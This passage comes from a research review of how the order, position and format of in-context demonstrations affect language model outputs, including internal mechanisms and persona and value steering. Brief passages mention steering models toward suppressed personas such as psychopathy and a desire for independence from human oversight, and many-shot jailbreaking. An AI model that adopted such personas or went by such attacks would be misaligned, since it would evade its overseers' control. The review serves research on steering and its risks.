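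Chung and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2, a stronger model than GPT-5-nano. They gave it the same geometry solutions in two orders, one moving gradually between related problems and the other shifting abruptly. With 16 examples, the gradual order scored 80.4% and the abrupt one 72.7%. With 128, the difference was under one point. On number theory, the gap was 2.4 points with 16 examples and 3.2 with 128. The effect of order is therefore not limited to small models, although these orders were designed to differ and random ones would probably have differed less.

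A demonstration taken from a survey pairs a short statement with a one-word answer, so it is more like a labelled example than a worked solution. This is some reason to expect the order of survey answers to matter less in long prompts. A demonstration in which a character reasons through a moral dilemma is more like the maths solutions.

### Moving the block and changing the layout

Moving the whole block of demonstrations can change a model's answers even when the order within the block stays the same. Cobbina and Zhou tested ten open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, placing a block of five demonstrations in each of the four positions in turn. On average, the models were most accurate when the block came at the start of the system prompt. Putting it after the user's question was usually worst, and on question-answering tasks it changed over 30% of predictions without making them more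 accurate. In the most extreme case they highlight, moving the block changed 45.5% of a small Qwen model's labels for news articles.

Larger models were generally less affected by where the examples were placed. When Cobbina and Zhou moved the block of examples from the start of the user's message to the start of the system prompt, the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 changed fewer than 10% of its answers on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, while the 3-billion-weight version changed over 20%. But no position was best for every model and task, and the largest Qwen model did slightly better on school science questions with the block after the question.

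Their result on the school maths problems should make us cautious about the measurement, because more than 90% of answers changed in nearly every model and position. That means fewer than 10% of the problems can have the same correct answer both times, so the two accuracies can't add up to more than 110%. But models with 70 billion weights normally solve most of these problems. Some positions may have disrupted how the models presented their answers, or the count may have included differences in wording.

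The same doubt applies to research on formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and varied only details such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after "Answer". Over 53 tasks, the median gap between the best and worst of ten formats was 7.5 points, and the largest, for a Llama-2 model, was 76. Like good orders, good formats transferred poorly between models. When one of the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama-2 models beat the other by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least two points in another.

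Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character separating the demonstrations, trying 30 options such as a comma or a hash sign. The gap in MMLU scores between the best and worst characters was 18.3 points for a Llama model, 23.5 for a Qwen model and 29.4 for a Gemma model. GPT-4o, which is much larger, scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?".

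That 45.6-point gap is largely due to one separator, the question mark. GPT-4o's mean over the 30 separators was 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. The question mark scored about four standard deviations below the mean and by itself accounts for more than half of the variance, while most separators gave broadly similar scores. A gap between best and worst also tends to widen as researchers try more variants, so it is a poor guide to what a typical user will see.

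Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are marked. Many tests compare the probabilities of the permitted answers, or search the response for an exact string. A model that gives the right answer in an unexpected form can then lose the mark, and how often this happens depends on the prompt. Hua and colleagues wrote 12 versions of each prompt, varying the instructions and the answer format, and had another language model judge whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. With this marking, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across prompts fell from 28 points to 0.5 on a set of school science questions. Rankings of four open models also became more consistent between prompts, with the average rank correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

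This is strong evidence that the largest formatting effects are partly marking errors, but weaker evidence that the answers themselves are stable. When human markers checked the answers, the verdict was the same under all 12 prompts for 73% of questions. Hua and colleagues take this as a sign of stability, but for the other 27%, answers were right under some prompts and wrong under others. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Any two prompts would disagree less often than this, since one odd result among the 12 is enough to break the agreement. However, the verdicts miss some changes in the answers, because two different wrong answers count as the same verdict.

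Their experiment also doesn't vary the order of demonstrations, so it doesn't show how much of the order effect would remain with better scoring. Both 2021 papers scored their labelling tasks by comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels, one of the methods that Hua and colleagues criticise, and this may have enlarged the gaps they found. But it can't fully explain the order effect, because the recency effect in fact completion appeared in answers that the model wrote freely, and Bertsch and colleagues counted changed predictions without using an answer key.

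### What changes when there is no answer key

Researchers can say that one order of film reviews is better than another because the task has right answers. If a model steered towards a persona prefers freedom with the examples in one order and equality with them in another, the experiment shows that order matters but not which answer the persona would give. Survey data can supply a target when the aim is to imitate a country, but there is no such data for a fictional character or a person who has given only five answers, so methods that pick the most accurate order can't be used in those cases.

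Bias is also harder to recognise without an answer key. Zhao and colleagues could tell that something was wrong when GPT-3 called 90% of reviews negative, because half of them were positive. If a persona disagrees with 90% of statements, the cause may be a recency effect, or the persona may be contrarian.

We also can't assume that the effect would be the same size on questions about values. Suppose that moving one demonstration to the end adds 1 to the log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds) of an answer. If the model previously gave that answer a probability of 50%, it now gives it 73%. If it started at 95%, it moves only to 98%. The same change in log-odds therefore changes the probability far more when the model is undecided. On a clear-cut film review, a capable model starts near certainty, which helps to explain why the largest GPT-3 was so steady on that task. On a question about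 freedom and equality, it may start near the middle, or post-training may have given it a firm preference that five examples barely move. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to record the probability of each answer under each order on questions about values, because accuracy scores and their standard deviations don't include that information.

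## What happens inside the network when the order changes

Order matters partly because of how nearly all large language models are designed, and partly because of what each one learned in training. Researchers study this by recording a network's internal activity, which can reveal correlations, or by altering that activity and checking whether the output changes, which tests cause and effect. None of these studies used demonstrations meant to steer a model's values, although one asked models for opinions.

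### Two demonstrations and a causal mask

Inside a model, every token has a vector, a list of numbers that at first represents only that token. The network updates the vectors in a series of layers, often several dozen of them. In each layer, components called attention heads copy information from some tokens' vectors into others, in amounts that depend on how well the tokens match. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the last token's final vector.

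The causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Suppose a prompt contains demonstration A, then demonstration B, then a question. In the first layer, A's tokens take in information only from A, while B's tokens take in information from both. In the second layer, the question's tokens draw on the resulting vectors, so they receive a version of B that A has already influenced. If the demonstrations swap places, the question's tokens instead receive a version of A that B has influenced, even though the prompt contains the same two demonstrations.

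A toy two-layer network illustrates the effect numerically. Suppose A, B and the question are single tokens with values a, b and q, and each token takes the unweighted average of all the values it can attend to.

```
                 A      B            question
Start            a      b            q
After layer 1    a      (a + b)/2    (a + b + q)/3
After layer 2                        (11a + 5b + 2q)/18
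```

In the order B–A, the final value is (5a + 11b + 2q)/18. After one layer the order makes no difference, but after two layers the first demonstration has more than twice the weight of the second. Without the mask, every token would average all three values, and the result would be (a + b + q)/3 in either order.

Real attention heads don't take plain averages, and training can cancel the first demonstration's advantage or reverse it. But order would be irrelevant only if training cancelled that advantage exactly for every prompt. In the sample prompt for Japan, the vectors for "I have confidence in the press" can include information from the earlier answer that family is important. If the two lines change places, the family answer comes later and those vectors can't include it.

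### What positional encoding adds

Positional encoding is a second way that order affects the output. A network needs either a mask or an encoding to distinguish "freedom before security" from "security before freedom". In the widely used rotary form, the match between two tokens depends partly on how far apart they are. Moving a demonstration closer to the question can therefore change how much the question's tokens draw on it, even if the demonstration itself stays the same.

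Chlon and colleagues gave every demonstration the same positions but left the causal mask in place. This cut the variation between orders about 21-fold. Order could then affect the output only through the mask, so the remaining twentieth of the variation presumably came from it. The mask's share of the usual effect may be different, because positions and the mask interact and the model had not trained on repeated positions. When they instead shifted each demonstration's position randomly, the variation stayed about as large as normal and the predictions became worse.

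They also trained small networks from scratch on coin-toss sequences, with either no positional encoding or one of four kinds. Without an encoding, the output was the same in every order, apart from rounding error. Chlon and colleagues conclude that order dependence comes from the encoding and not from the architecture. This conclusion is too broad for ordinary language models, where the causal mask can also make the output depend on order. The small networks pooled the tokens in a way that ignores order unless an encoding supplies it, so the mask could not have this effect.

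In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) trained networks with both the mask and the encoding, with only one of them, and with neither. They gave each network strings of random words and measured how strongly the final vector responded to small changes in each tenth of the string. The opening words had markedly more influence only when the mask was present, which agrees with the toy calculation. Without the mask, the closing words kept their strong influence under one type of encoding but lost it under two others, including the rotary type. These comparisons show how the architecture affects a vector's sensitivity to changes in nonsense text, but the effects may not carry over to a trained model's answers.

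A model can also retrieve an item by its position. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) describes an "ordering ID", an internal marker of an item's place in a sequence, which the model can use for retrieval much as it might use the item's content. The paper argues that these markers are harder to form when only layers that attend to a short span of text receive positional encoding. A model with such markers could retrieve an answer because it came last, regardless of the question. Some proposed remedies for order sensitivity change the attention mask or positional encoding, but they have to preserve word order within each demonstration.

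### Prompts that share a first example

Pham and colleagues also studied trained models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5. They put five demonstrations in all 120 orders before the same question and recorded the last token's final vector for each prompt. The tasks included labelling reviews and reversing strings of letters. They sorted the 120 vectors into 20 clusters, and prompts in the same cluster tended to share their first demonstration and, to a lesser extent, their last. They were less likely to share the middle ones. This is a correlation between the order of the demonstrations and the model's internal state. Two prompts with similar vectors can still lead to different answers if the model gives those answers nearly equal probability.

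Pham and colleagues explain the first demonstration's influence with a proof about an idealised network with unlimited layers. In such a network, all the vectors in a prompt gradually converge on one point. A causal mask prevents later tokens from affecting the first token's vector, so two prompts that start with the same token must converge on the same point.

The theorem can't explain the clusters on its own, because it only requires the first token to match, not the whole first demonstration. All 120 versions of the Japanese prompt start with the word "Fill", so in the idealised network they would all end up with the same vector, as would any other prompt starting with "Fill". Real networks stop long before the vectors become identical, and Pham and colleagues offer the theorem only as a partial explanation.

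They also measured attention in Qwen2.5-72B, where the last token gave 80% to 90% of its attention to the first token throughout the first half of the network. Many models use the first token as an "attention sink", where a head puts attention it doesn't need elsewhere, so this figure doesn't show that the first token's content matters that much.

The clusters don't necessarily conflict with the recency effect that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3, because the two studies measured different things. A first demonstration can affect how the network encodes everything after it, while the model is still most likely to repeat the last answer.

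### Readers and brakes

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three open models with three to four billion weights use demonstrations. Their prompts listed up to twelve short sentences, each followed by a label, and the model had to label one more. Most labels were arbitrary, such as "foo" for one kind of sentence and "bar" for another, so the model had to learn their meaning from the prompt.

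In the middle layers, about twenty heads write the type of each sentence into the vector of the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, about ninety "reader" heads find the labels of sentences that have the same type as the new sentence, and copy those labels towards the output. The process is similar to a table lookup.

Gao and Gao found that the readers are biased toward later labels, by 0.5 to 0.85 nats between the first position and the last. A nat is a difference of 1 in a natural logarithm, or a factor of about 2.7, so if the first and last labels matched equally well, the last would get about 1.6 to 2.3 times as much attention.

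About two dozen other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, work against the most recent label. They tested what a group of heads does by knocking it out, replacing each head's output with its average over many prompts. This removes the head's contribution specific to the prompt but keeps its typical output. They measured the change in the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label. As a control, they knocked out the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

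| Heads knocked out in Qwen3-4B | Change in margin (nats) | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|
| 20 readers | −0.74 | +0.02 |
| 24 brakes | +1.39 | +0.22 |

Without the brake heads, the model was more confident in the right label on average, but it also preferred whichever label came last. The brakes therefore reduce the model's confidence but keep recent examples from dominating its answer. Knocking them out changed the output far more than the random controls did, which is good evidence that these heads are responsible. Knocking out 24 brakes in Llama-3.2-3B had an even larger effect (1.90 nats).

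This balance holds on average but not in every prompt. Reordering the twelve demonstrations left the mean margin unchanged, but it moved the margin by more than a nat in half of the prompts. The mean margin on twelve-demonstration prompts was about 0.68 nats, which gives the correct label a 66% chance against the other. A drop of one nat would reduce that to 42%, and the model would choose the wrong label.

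The direction of the bias can also depend on the number of examples. With twelve examples, the brakes roughly offset the readers' bias toward late labels. With six, the brakes clearly pushed against recent labels. The overall order effect changed sign between six and twelve examples in both Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. Steering prompts often have about five examples, so we can't assume that the last one pulls the model most strongly toward its own answer.

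A model could complete a yes-or-no persona prompt by copying an earlier answer, but it could not complete the Japanese prompt this way because none of the demonstrations has "freedom" or "equality" as its answer. The model must instead infer what kind of person would give the other answers, and Gao and Gao did not study that kind of inference.

Words like "freedom" also have meaning for the model before it sees any examples. When Gao and Gao used meaningful labels, such as "animal" and "food", about half of the margin depended on the demonstrations. The other half depended on the meaning of the words and mostly came from outside the lookup mechanism. In a value prompt, a model's existing leaning towards one answer could similarly add to or cancel the effect of the examples.

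### One example that disagrees

Demonstrations of values often seem to conflict. The Japanese prompt ranks freedom below security, but the majority ranks freedom above equality. Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, studied a simpler conflict, in which one example was wrong. One task was to infer from solved sums which arithmetic operation an unknown symbol stood for, and the other was to learn the meanings of invented words. They corrupted one demonstration at a time, in each position in turn, and tested four models with up to eight billion weights.

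A single bad example reduced accuracy by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. Accuracy still dropped clearly even alongside seven correct examples. The same corruption reduced accuracy more in some positions than in others, even though every example was equally informative. When the corruption made Qwen3-4B change a right answer to a wrong one, the new answer followed the corrupted operation 81% of the time.

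To see where this happens, Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect each operation from the model's internal vectors. The classifiers detected both the correct and the corrupted operation in the early and middle layers. The researchers also converted the vectors at each layer into next-token probabilities and found that the model favoured particular answers only in the late layers. They take this to suggest that the network first represents both rules and later resolves the conflict between them. Both measurements are correlational, since information can be present in a vector without affecting the output.

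The causal evidence comes from switching off attention heads. One group of heads, mostly in the early and middle layers, attended to some positions more than others, and their output changed sharply when the example there was corrupted. Switching off eight of these heads in Llama-3.2-3B improved accuracy under corruption by 11% in relative terms, while switching off random heads made accuracy worse. Across the models, switching off heads from this group also moderately reduced the differences between positions. But Llama-3.2-3B did not improve at all with only five heads switched off, and Qwen3-4B never gained more than 2%. These heads contribute to the problem, but are probably a small part of it.

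In this experiment, a model should discount the odd example, because seven others contradict it. In value steering, though, an unusual answer may be the most useful thing in the prompt. For example, someone can be religious and support legal abortion without either answer being a mistake. If the network gives the unusual answer too much weight in one position and too little in another, two orders of the same examples could make the model answer as noticeably different people.

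### When examples look like the model's own answers

Demonstrations can appear as a list, as in the Japanese prompt, or as a chat. In a chat, each example is a user question followed by an answer in the model's own turn, and nothing in the text marks the answer as the developer's. Any tendency to be influenced by its own earlier answers can therefore affect how a model responds to demonstrations.

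Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured this tendency in 22 open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download), with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. The prompt asked the model to answer as a randomly selected adult taking an opinion survey. It then contained one yes-or-no question, an inserted answer and a second question about the same subject. There were 120 subjects, including sports, foods and social groups, and 3,600 ordered pairs of questions. One pair might ask whether most politicians are honest and then whether they are competent. Armstrong ran each pair twice, changing only the first answer from Yes to No, and defined the "coupling" between the questions as the shift in the log-odds of the second:

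```
coupling(Q1, Q2) = L(Q2 after Yes to Q1) − L(Q2 after No to Q1)

where L = ln( probability of Yes / probability of No )
```

If the model gives the second question a 73% chance of Yes after a first Yes and 50% after a first No, the coupling is the difference in log-odds, about 1 − 0 = 1 nat. A positive coupling means the second answer shifts toward the first, and a negative one means it shifts away.

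In 21 of the models, changing the first answer shifted the probability of a Yes to the second question by an average of 6 to 22 percentage points. In the other model, Qwen3-0.6B, the shift was 71 points. Some influence is reasonable, since someone who has called a tomato a fruit is less likely to call it a vegetable. Coupling therefore mixes sensible consistency with unwanted carry-over.

Armstrong compared three models before and after post-training, and the share of pairs with positive coupling fell in each: from 93% to 48% in Mistral-7B, from 74% to 52% in Qwen3-4B and from 63% to 44% in Qwen2.5-7B. In chat models, a recent "yes" can make the next "yes" less likely, so the recency effect in GPT-3, which had no such post-training, may be a poor guide to how they behave.

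Armstrong then looked for the internal trace of the first answer. Subtracting the vector for "No" from the vector for "Yes" at that point in the text gives a direction, which was largely shared across topics. Armstrong removed this direction by holding each vector's component along it at its average for ordinary text, throughout a range of layers. This left at most 17% of the coupling in every model. In the 19 post-trained models, removing a random direction instead left at least 75%.

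The removal is a causal test showing that the coupling depends on this direction. But the direction seems to carry partly a general tendency to say yes or no, and not only the influence of earlier answers, because even a gentler removal that left the first token alone reversed 34% of Qwen3-4B's answers to questions asked on their own, and 40% of Qwen3-1.7B's. Armstrong also found that question pairs with similar directions had more positive coupling, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.85, but this evidence is correlational.

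The experiment has the same form as a one-example steering prompt in chat format, but it doesn't vary the order of several examples. We can infer that each example's answer leaves a trace that affects later answers, but not how five such traces combine or whether traces from later examples are stronger.

The system prompt also affected how models used the earlier answer. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later post-trained release, 12% of pairs had positive coupling when the prompt described a survey respondent, and 81% did when it described a helpful assistant. The ten attention heads that accounted for all of the coupling under the survey prompt pushed in the opposite direction under the assistant prompt. Armstrong compared the two prompts in five other models, and those models used largely the same heads under both.

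Developers often combine a description of a persona with examples of its answers. In most of these models, changing the description would probably not change the examples' effect much. But in at least one, it could reverse the effect of an earlier "yes" on the next answer, so order sensitivity measured under one system prompt may not hold under another.

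## Experiments on which examples, and how many, steer a persona

Persona experiments mostly test which examples to put in a prompt and how many, using a single order for each set. They measure how far a few examples can shift a model's answers to questions about character and values, and how stable those answers then are. This is relevant to order because reordering matters most when a model is close to undecided.

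### Choosing three examples

Choi and Li call their method for choosing examples PICLe, short for Persona In-Context Learning. They tested it on 99 personas from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, ranging from agreeableness to a desire for independence from human oversight. Each persona comes with 500 statements it would agree with and 500 it would reject. Choi and Li kept 300 of these for testing and used the other 700 as a pool of possible examples. The model had to answer whether it would say each test statement, so always answering yes would score about 50%.

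PICLe treats a language model as a mixture of personas, each with its own way of answering:

```
P(answer | prompt) = sum over all personas of
                     P(answer | prompt, persona) × P(persona | prompt)
```

Steering then means bringing the last factor close to 1 for the target persona. By Bayes' rule, a statement x raises the probability of that persona by the ratio P(x | persona) / P(x), so the best examples are those with the highest ratio. The original model supplies the denominator. For the numerator, Choi and Li fine-tuned a copy of the model on the pool of statements, which gives a "persona model". Each statement's score is the logarithm of the ratio:

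```
score(x) = log p(x | persona model) − log p(x | original model)
```

The log-probabilities below are invented, for a persona with an interest in literature.

| Statement | Persona model | Original model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading is an important part of my life | −14 | −16 | 2 |
| I enjoy discussing what books and poems mean | −25 | −30 | 5 |

The second statement is less probable than the first under both models. But fine-tuning made it about 148 times as probable (e⁵), and the first only about 7 times (e²), so PICLe would choose the second. The real selections followed this pattern. For literature, PICLe picked long, specific statements, while choosing the statements most probable under the original model produced lines like "Books are an important part of my life." Long statements also have more room to score highly because the score is summed over tokens.

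Choi and Li compared PICLe with other ways of choosing three examples. The results below are for the 7-billion-weight chat version of Llama-2, a 2023 model. With no examples, the model matched the persona on 65.5% of the test statements.

| How the three examples were chosen | From all statements | Only from statements the persona agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| The model was least certain how to answer | 69.8% | 88.6% |
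| Most probable under the original model | 71.8% | 87.0% |
| At random | 79.7% | 91.5% |
| Most similar to the test statement | 84.6% | 92.4% |
| PICLe (PICLe+ in the last column) | 88.1% | 93.1% |

Examples also did better than descriptions. Asking the model to adopt a named persona gave 53.9%, worse than no steering, and a one-sentence description of the persona gave 74.9%.

### What the examples contain

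The second column of results is more useful than the first to someone writing a prompt. Choosing examples at random from only the statements the persona agrees with added 11.8 points over choosing at random from the full pool. PICLe gained 8.4 points over that same baseline. With the restriction in place, PICLe+ beat random choice by only 1.6 points, and its 0.7-point lead over the similarity method was not significant at the 5% level.

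The restriction makes every example describe the persona rather than its opposite, and it also makes every answer "yes". Without it, about one in eight random draws of three examples from the full pool contains only "no" answers, and the model must then infer a narcissistic persona from three statements a narcissist would reject.

This may be part of why PICLe works. It doesn't use the answers when it chooses from the full pool, but Choi and Li list 18 statements it chose for six personas, and the persona agrees with 16 of them. When the most probable statements were chosen for the same personas, the persona agreed with only 4 of 18. For narcissism, that method picked "I still have a lot to learn", "It's not all about me" and "It's not about me". Six personas are too few to be sure, but they suggest that PICLe's score worked partly by finding statements the persona would endorse.

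Prompts with three "yes" answers also test whether the model just copies the answers in its examples, as GPT-3 tended to do with film reviews. Llama-2 mostly didn't copy them. When the examples were randomly chosen from statements the persona agrees with, it got 8.5% of the test statements wrong. Even if every error was a mistaken "yes", it would have said yes to only about 17% of the statements that the persona rejects.

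It's less clear how to apply the lesson to a country. A persona's statements can be divided into those that fit and those that don't, but a national survey has no set of statements that don't fit to discard. The nearest equivalent may be to choose questions on which a large majority of the country gives a different answer from the model's usual one.

Choi and Li's main results do not compare orders. In an appendix they write that the order of the examples had a "non-trivial impact on performance", but they give no figures. To deal with this, they always put the highest-scoring example last, next to the question. Every percentage in the table therefore comes from one ordering rule, and PICLe's lead over random choice, which has no scores to sort by, may include some benefit from the ordering. The theory behind PICLe gives no reason for such a rule, because it adds up the examples' scores,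 and the sum is the same in any order.

With PICLe's examples, Llama-2 assigned its chosen answers an average probability of 97%, while Vicuna, a version of Llama-2 without training on human preferences, averaged 68%. Reordering the examples would probably change Vicuna's answers more often because it was less certain of them, though Llama-2 could still have been unsure of some answers despite its high average.

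The ranking of methods also changed between models. Choosing the examples the model was least certain about was the worst method on Llama-2 but the second best on Vicuna. On the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the similarity method fell from second place to last, at 62.9%, compared with 71.0% for random choice and 76.0% for PICLe. Most rules for choosing persona examples seem to transfer poorly between models, as good orders did in the labelling experiments.

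### How many examples it takes

In Choi and Li's experiment, the first example produced most of the gain. One PICLe example raised Llama-2's score from 65.5% to 82.7%, three raised it to 88.1% and ten to 92.3%. Ten random examples gave 87.9%, about the same as three PICLe examples, so a user who cannot score statements could make up for it by using seven more.

These are averages over 99 personas, many of which a chat model adopts easily. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, concentrated on personas that post-training suppresses, including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. They used the same Anthropic statements, gave the models between 0 and 128 examples in chat format, and recorded the probability of the answer that fits the persona. That probability rose slowly at first, then quickly,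 and then levelled off. They describe the curve with a formula in which N is the number of examples:

```
log-odds of the persona's answer = b + γ × N^(1−α)
```

Here b is the log-odds with no examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α makes each further example count for less. With α at 0, every example would add the same amount, as in the Bayesian product rule. The model is evenly split when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at

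```
N* = (−b / γ)^(1 / (1−α))
```

Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, values chosen for easy arithmetic. The log-odds are then √N − 4, and the transition comes at 16 examples. The last column adds a hypothetical reordering that raises the log-odds by 1.

| Examples | Log-odds | Probability of the persona's answer | After a helpful reordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | −1 | 27% | 50% |
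| 16 | 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 1 | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 4 | 98% | 99% |

The change looks sudden when the number of examples is plotted on a logarithmic scale. The probability rises from 24% with 8 examples to 84% with 32, which is two doublings.

At 16 examples, the reordering has as much effect as adding nine more examples, but at 64 it has almost none. The shape of the curve suggests that a change of order could easily tip a model near its transition. Bigelow and colleagues averaged the results of 100 random sequences for each value of N before fitting the formula, so they did not measure how much the order contributed. A shift of 1 is at least plausible. Gao and Gao found that reordering twelve demonstrations moved the margin by more than that in half of their prompts, though their task was labelling sentences.

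Averaging can also hide differences between prompts. An average of 50% could mean that the model is undecided on every prompt, or that it is almost certain of "yes" on half of them and "no" on the rest. In the second case, each prompt would have its own abrupt transition, and the smooth curve would not describe any of them. The choice of examples, their order and the test question could all contribute to the differences between prompts. Bigelow and colleagues acknowledge that their formula fits averages better than raw data.

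On those averages, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the observed probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B. This figure comes from combining the examples with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. In the formula, the vector shifts only b. The predictions were for vector strengths left out of the fitting, but the example counts and personas were the same. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the effects of the two kinds of steering add together, but weaker evidence that the formula would predict results for a new persona.

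The number of examples needed to reach the transition varied by model and persona. Llama-3.1-70B began to match the personas after a few examples, while smaller models often needed more. Personas that started with a higher probability, such as an interest in science, also needed fewer examples. A five-example prompt could therefore fall before the transition in one model and after it in another, and this alone could make the two models differ greatly in order sensitivity. Bigelow and colleagues warn that behaviour "might suddenly and dramatically change" past such a threshold. They are concerned about many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker fills a prompt with examples of harmful behaviour.

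All the examples in the persona experiments fitted the persona. For mixed examples, the derivation behind the formula uses the number that fit minus the number that don't, so a contrary example cancels a supporting one regardless of its position. Jiao and colleagues found that position did matter when one demonstration was corrupted, though their tasks used arithmetic and invented words. A country's survey answers would be a harder test of the formula than psychopathy, because they rarely all favour the same end of a single trait.

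### Models that resist steering

Some personas are harder to steer a model towards than others. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, using six small open models and 32 traits from the Anthropic dataset. They steered by description, listing statements in the system prompt as principles the model must follow, with no questions or answers. Their index is how far the model's answers move towards one end of a trait, as a share of the distance between the two ends.

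With one statement, Llama-3-8B moved 0.22 towards the trait on average and 0.56 away from it. Part of this imbalance is due to lack of room. To move down by 0.56, the model must have started at least that far above the bottom of the scale, which left at most 0.44 above it, and it used about half of that. IBM's Granite-7B moved only 0.05 towards the trait and 0.16 away from it. More statements generally steered a model further, but the effect sometimes shrank as Miehling and colleagues added them, most noticeably in Phi-3-medium. They suggest that defences against many-shot jailbreaking may partly explain this, since the steering prompts look similar to the attack.

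Sorensen and colleagues tested whether post-training weakens the effect of examples. They compared Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models before and after post-training on tasks that require a model to adapt to a particular person or source. Post-training significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7, two of which involved predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer. On ordinary tasks with right answers, post-training improved performance in 8 of 24 comparisons and worsened it in 2, so the decline is fairly specific to steering. A model can therefore use its demonstrations well in a labelling experiment and still largely disregard a set of survey answers.

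One task was to predict a person's World Values Survey answers from up to 21 of their other answers. Post-training lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its average log loss from 1.50 to 4.10. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability it gave to the person's real answer fell from 22% to under 2%. The post-trained model was far too confident when it was wrong. If such a model gave stable answers when the examples were reordered, that might be because the examples hardly affected it.

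Sorensen and colleagues' remedy, Spectrum Tuning, trains a model on many collections of examples, each from one person or one source. The model learns to predict each output from the ones before it, and the examples are shuffled so that their order carries no information. On the World Values Survey task, the tuned Qwen3 model reached 44.3% accuracy, compared with 41.1% for the pretrained model and 40.6% for the developer's post-trained version. Across five multiple-choice tasks and three models, Spectrum Tuning gave a lower loss than the pretrained model in 14 of 15 cases and tied in the other. Shuffling the examples in training is also a reason to expect less sensitivity to their order, but these accuracy and loss results don't measure that sensitivity.

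Commercial post-training combines many objectives, so comparing models before and after it can't identify which objective causes the damage. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, isolated one possible cause. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to prefer one side on questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They covered six such value dimensions, with a separate training run for each side. During training, they repeatedly tested whether the model could still take the other side when told to. They showed the answers in both orders and averaged the probabilities so that option order could not determine the result.

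The trained side quickly became the models' default, even on topics left out of the training. With more training, the models also stopped following instructions to take the opposite side. Usually they could no longer identify which answer expressed that side. Less often, they identified the right answer but didn't give it.

Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama-3.1 models only to recognise which answer belonged to which side. Both recognition and steerability rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models mostly kept their defaults. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for some of the recovery in steerability. But the recovery at least shows that the earlier training had not erased the models' ability to be steered.

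These models received an explicit instruction, which made their task easier than inferring a value from examples. A model that can't recognise a group-minded answer even with a description of the value would presumably gain little from five unlabelled examples of such answers. Dierking and colleagues did not test this, and they deliberately made their one-sided training more extreme than a normal product's.

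### Predicting one person's other answers

The most recent models do use a person's earlier answers, though when given only a few, they may do little more than match similar questions. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl (2026), in *LLMs as survey respondents*, gave Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small part of a respondent's answers and had them predict the rest. The surveys covered attitudes to self-driving cars (500 respondents) and light electric vehicles (426 respondents), so the experiment steered models towards an individual's opinions but not towards moral or cultural values.

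Survey questions often overlap in meaning. For example, someone who intends to use a self-driving car probably also plans to buy one, so predicting the second answer from the first takes no insight into the person. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl therefore built a simple baseline that turns every question and answer into a sentence, such as "I agree that...", and picks the new answer whose sentence is closest in meaning to one the respondent has already given.

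With half of the answers known, the baseline's agreement with the real answers was 0.41 on the first survey and 0.38 on the second, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a smaller check with 100 respondents, also with half of the answers known, the three language models scored between 0.54 and 0.62. When the system prompt told them to contradict the earlier answers, agreement fell to between −0.33 and −0.45. The models must have been using those answers, because otherwise the instruction could not have reversed the agreement.

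The language models lost their advantage over the baseline, a similarity rule, in one condition, when only a fifth of the answers to the light-vehicle survey were known. That is about four of 21 answers, close to the length of the prompt for Japan. The models still beat the baseline on the self-driving survey with a fifth of the answers known, but that survey's data are public and may have been in the training text. The light-vehicle data are unpublished, so that survey is the fairer test, and its result is a reason for caution about very short prompts.

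Each model also rated certain questions too high or too low no matter how many answers it was given, so steering did not remove all of its own bias. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl shuffled the questions separately for each respondent, which keeps any one order from distorting the averages. They did not test the same respondent's answers in a second order, so the experiment can't show how much the predictions for one person depend on the order.

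If a model relies on the most similar earlier question, whether that question is in the prompt should matter more than where it appears. A similarity rule like the baseline makes the same prediction whatever the order of the known answers. But the attention heads that Gao and Gao studied favoured later labels among equally good matches. If a person gave different answers to two similar questions, a model's predictions for that person might therefore depend on which answer came last, though this has not been tested.

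### The value or the surface feature

A model can learn the wrong thing about a person even from examples that match the person's choices perfectly. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe a patient who always chooses doctors who take time to explain the options, all of whom happen to be family physicians. An assistant could learn from these choices to recommend family physicians rather than doctors of any specialty who explain things well.

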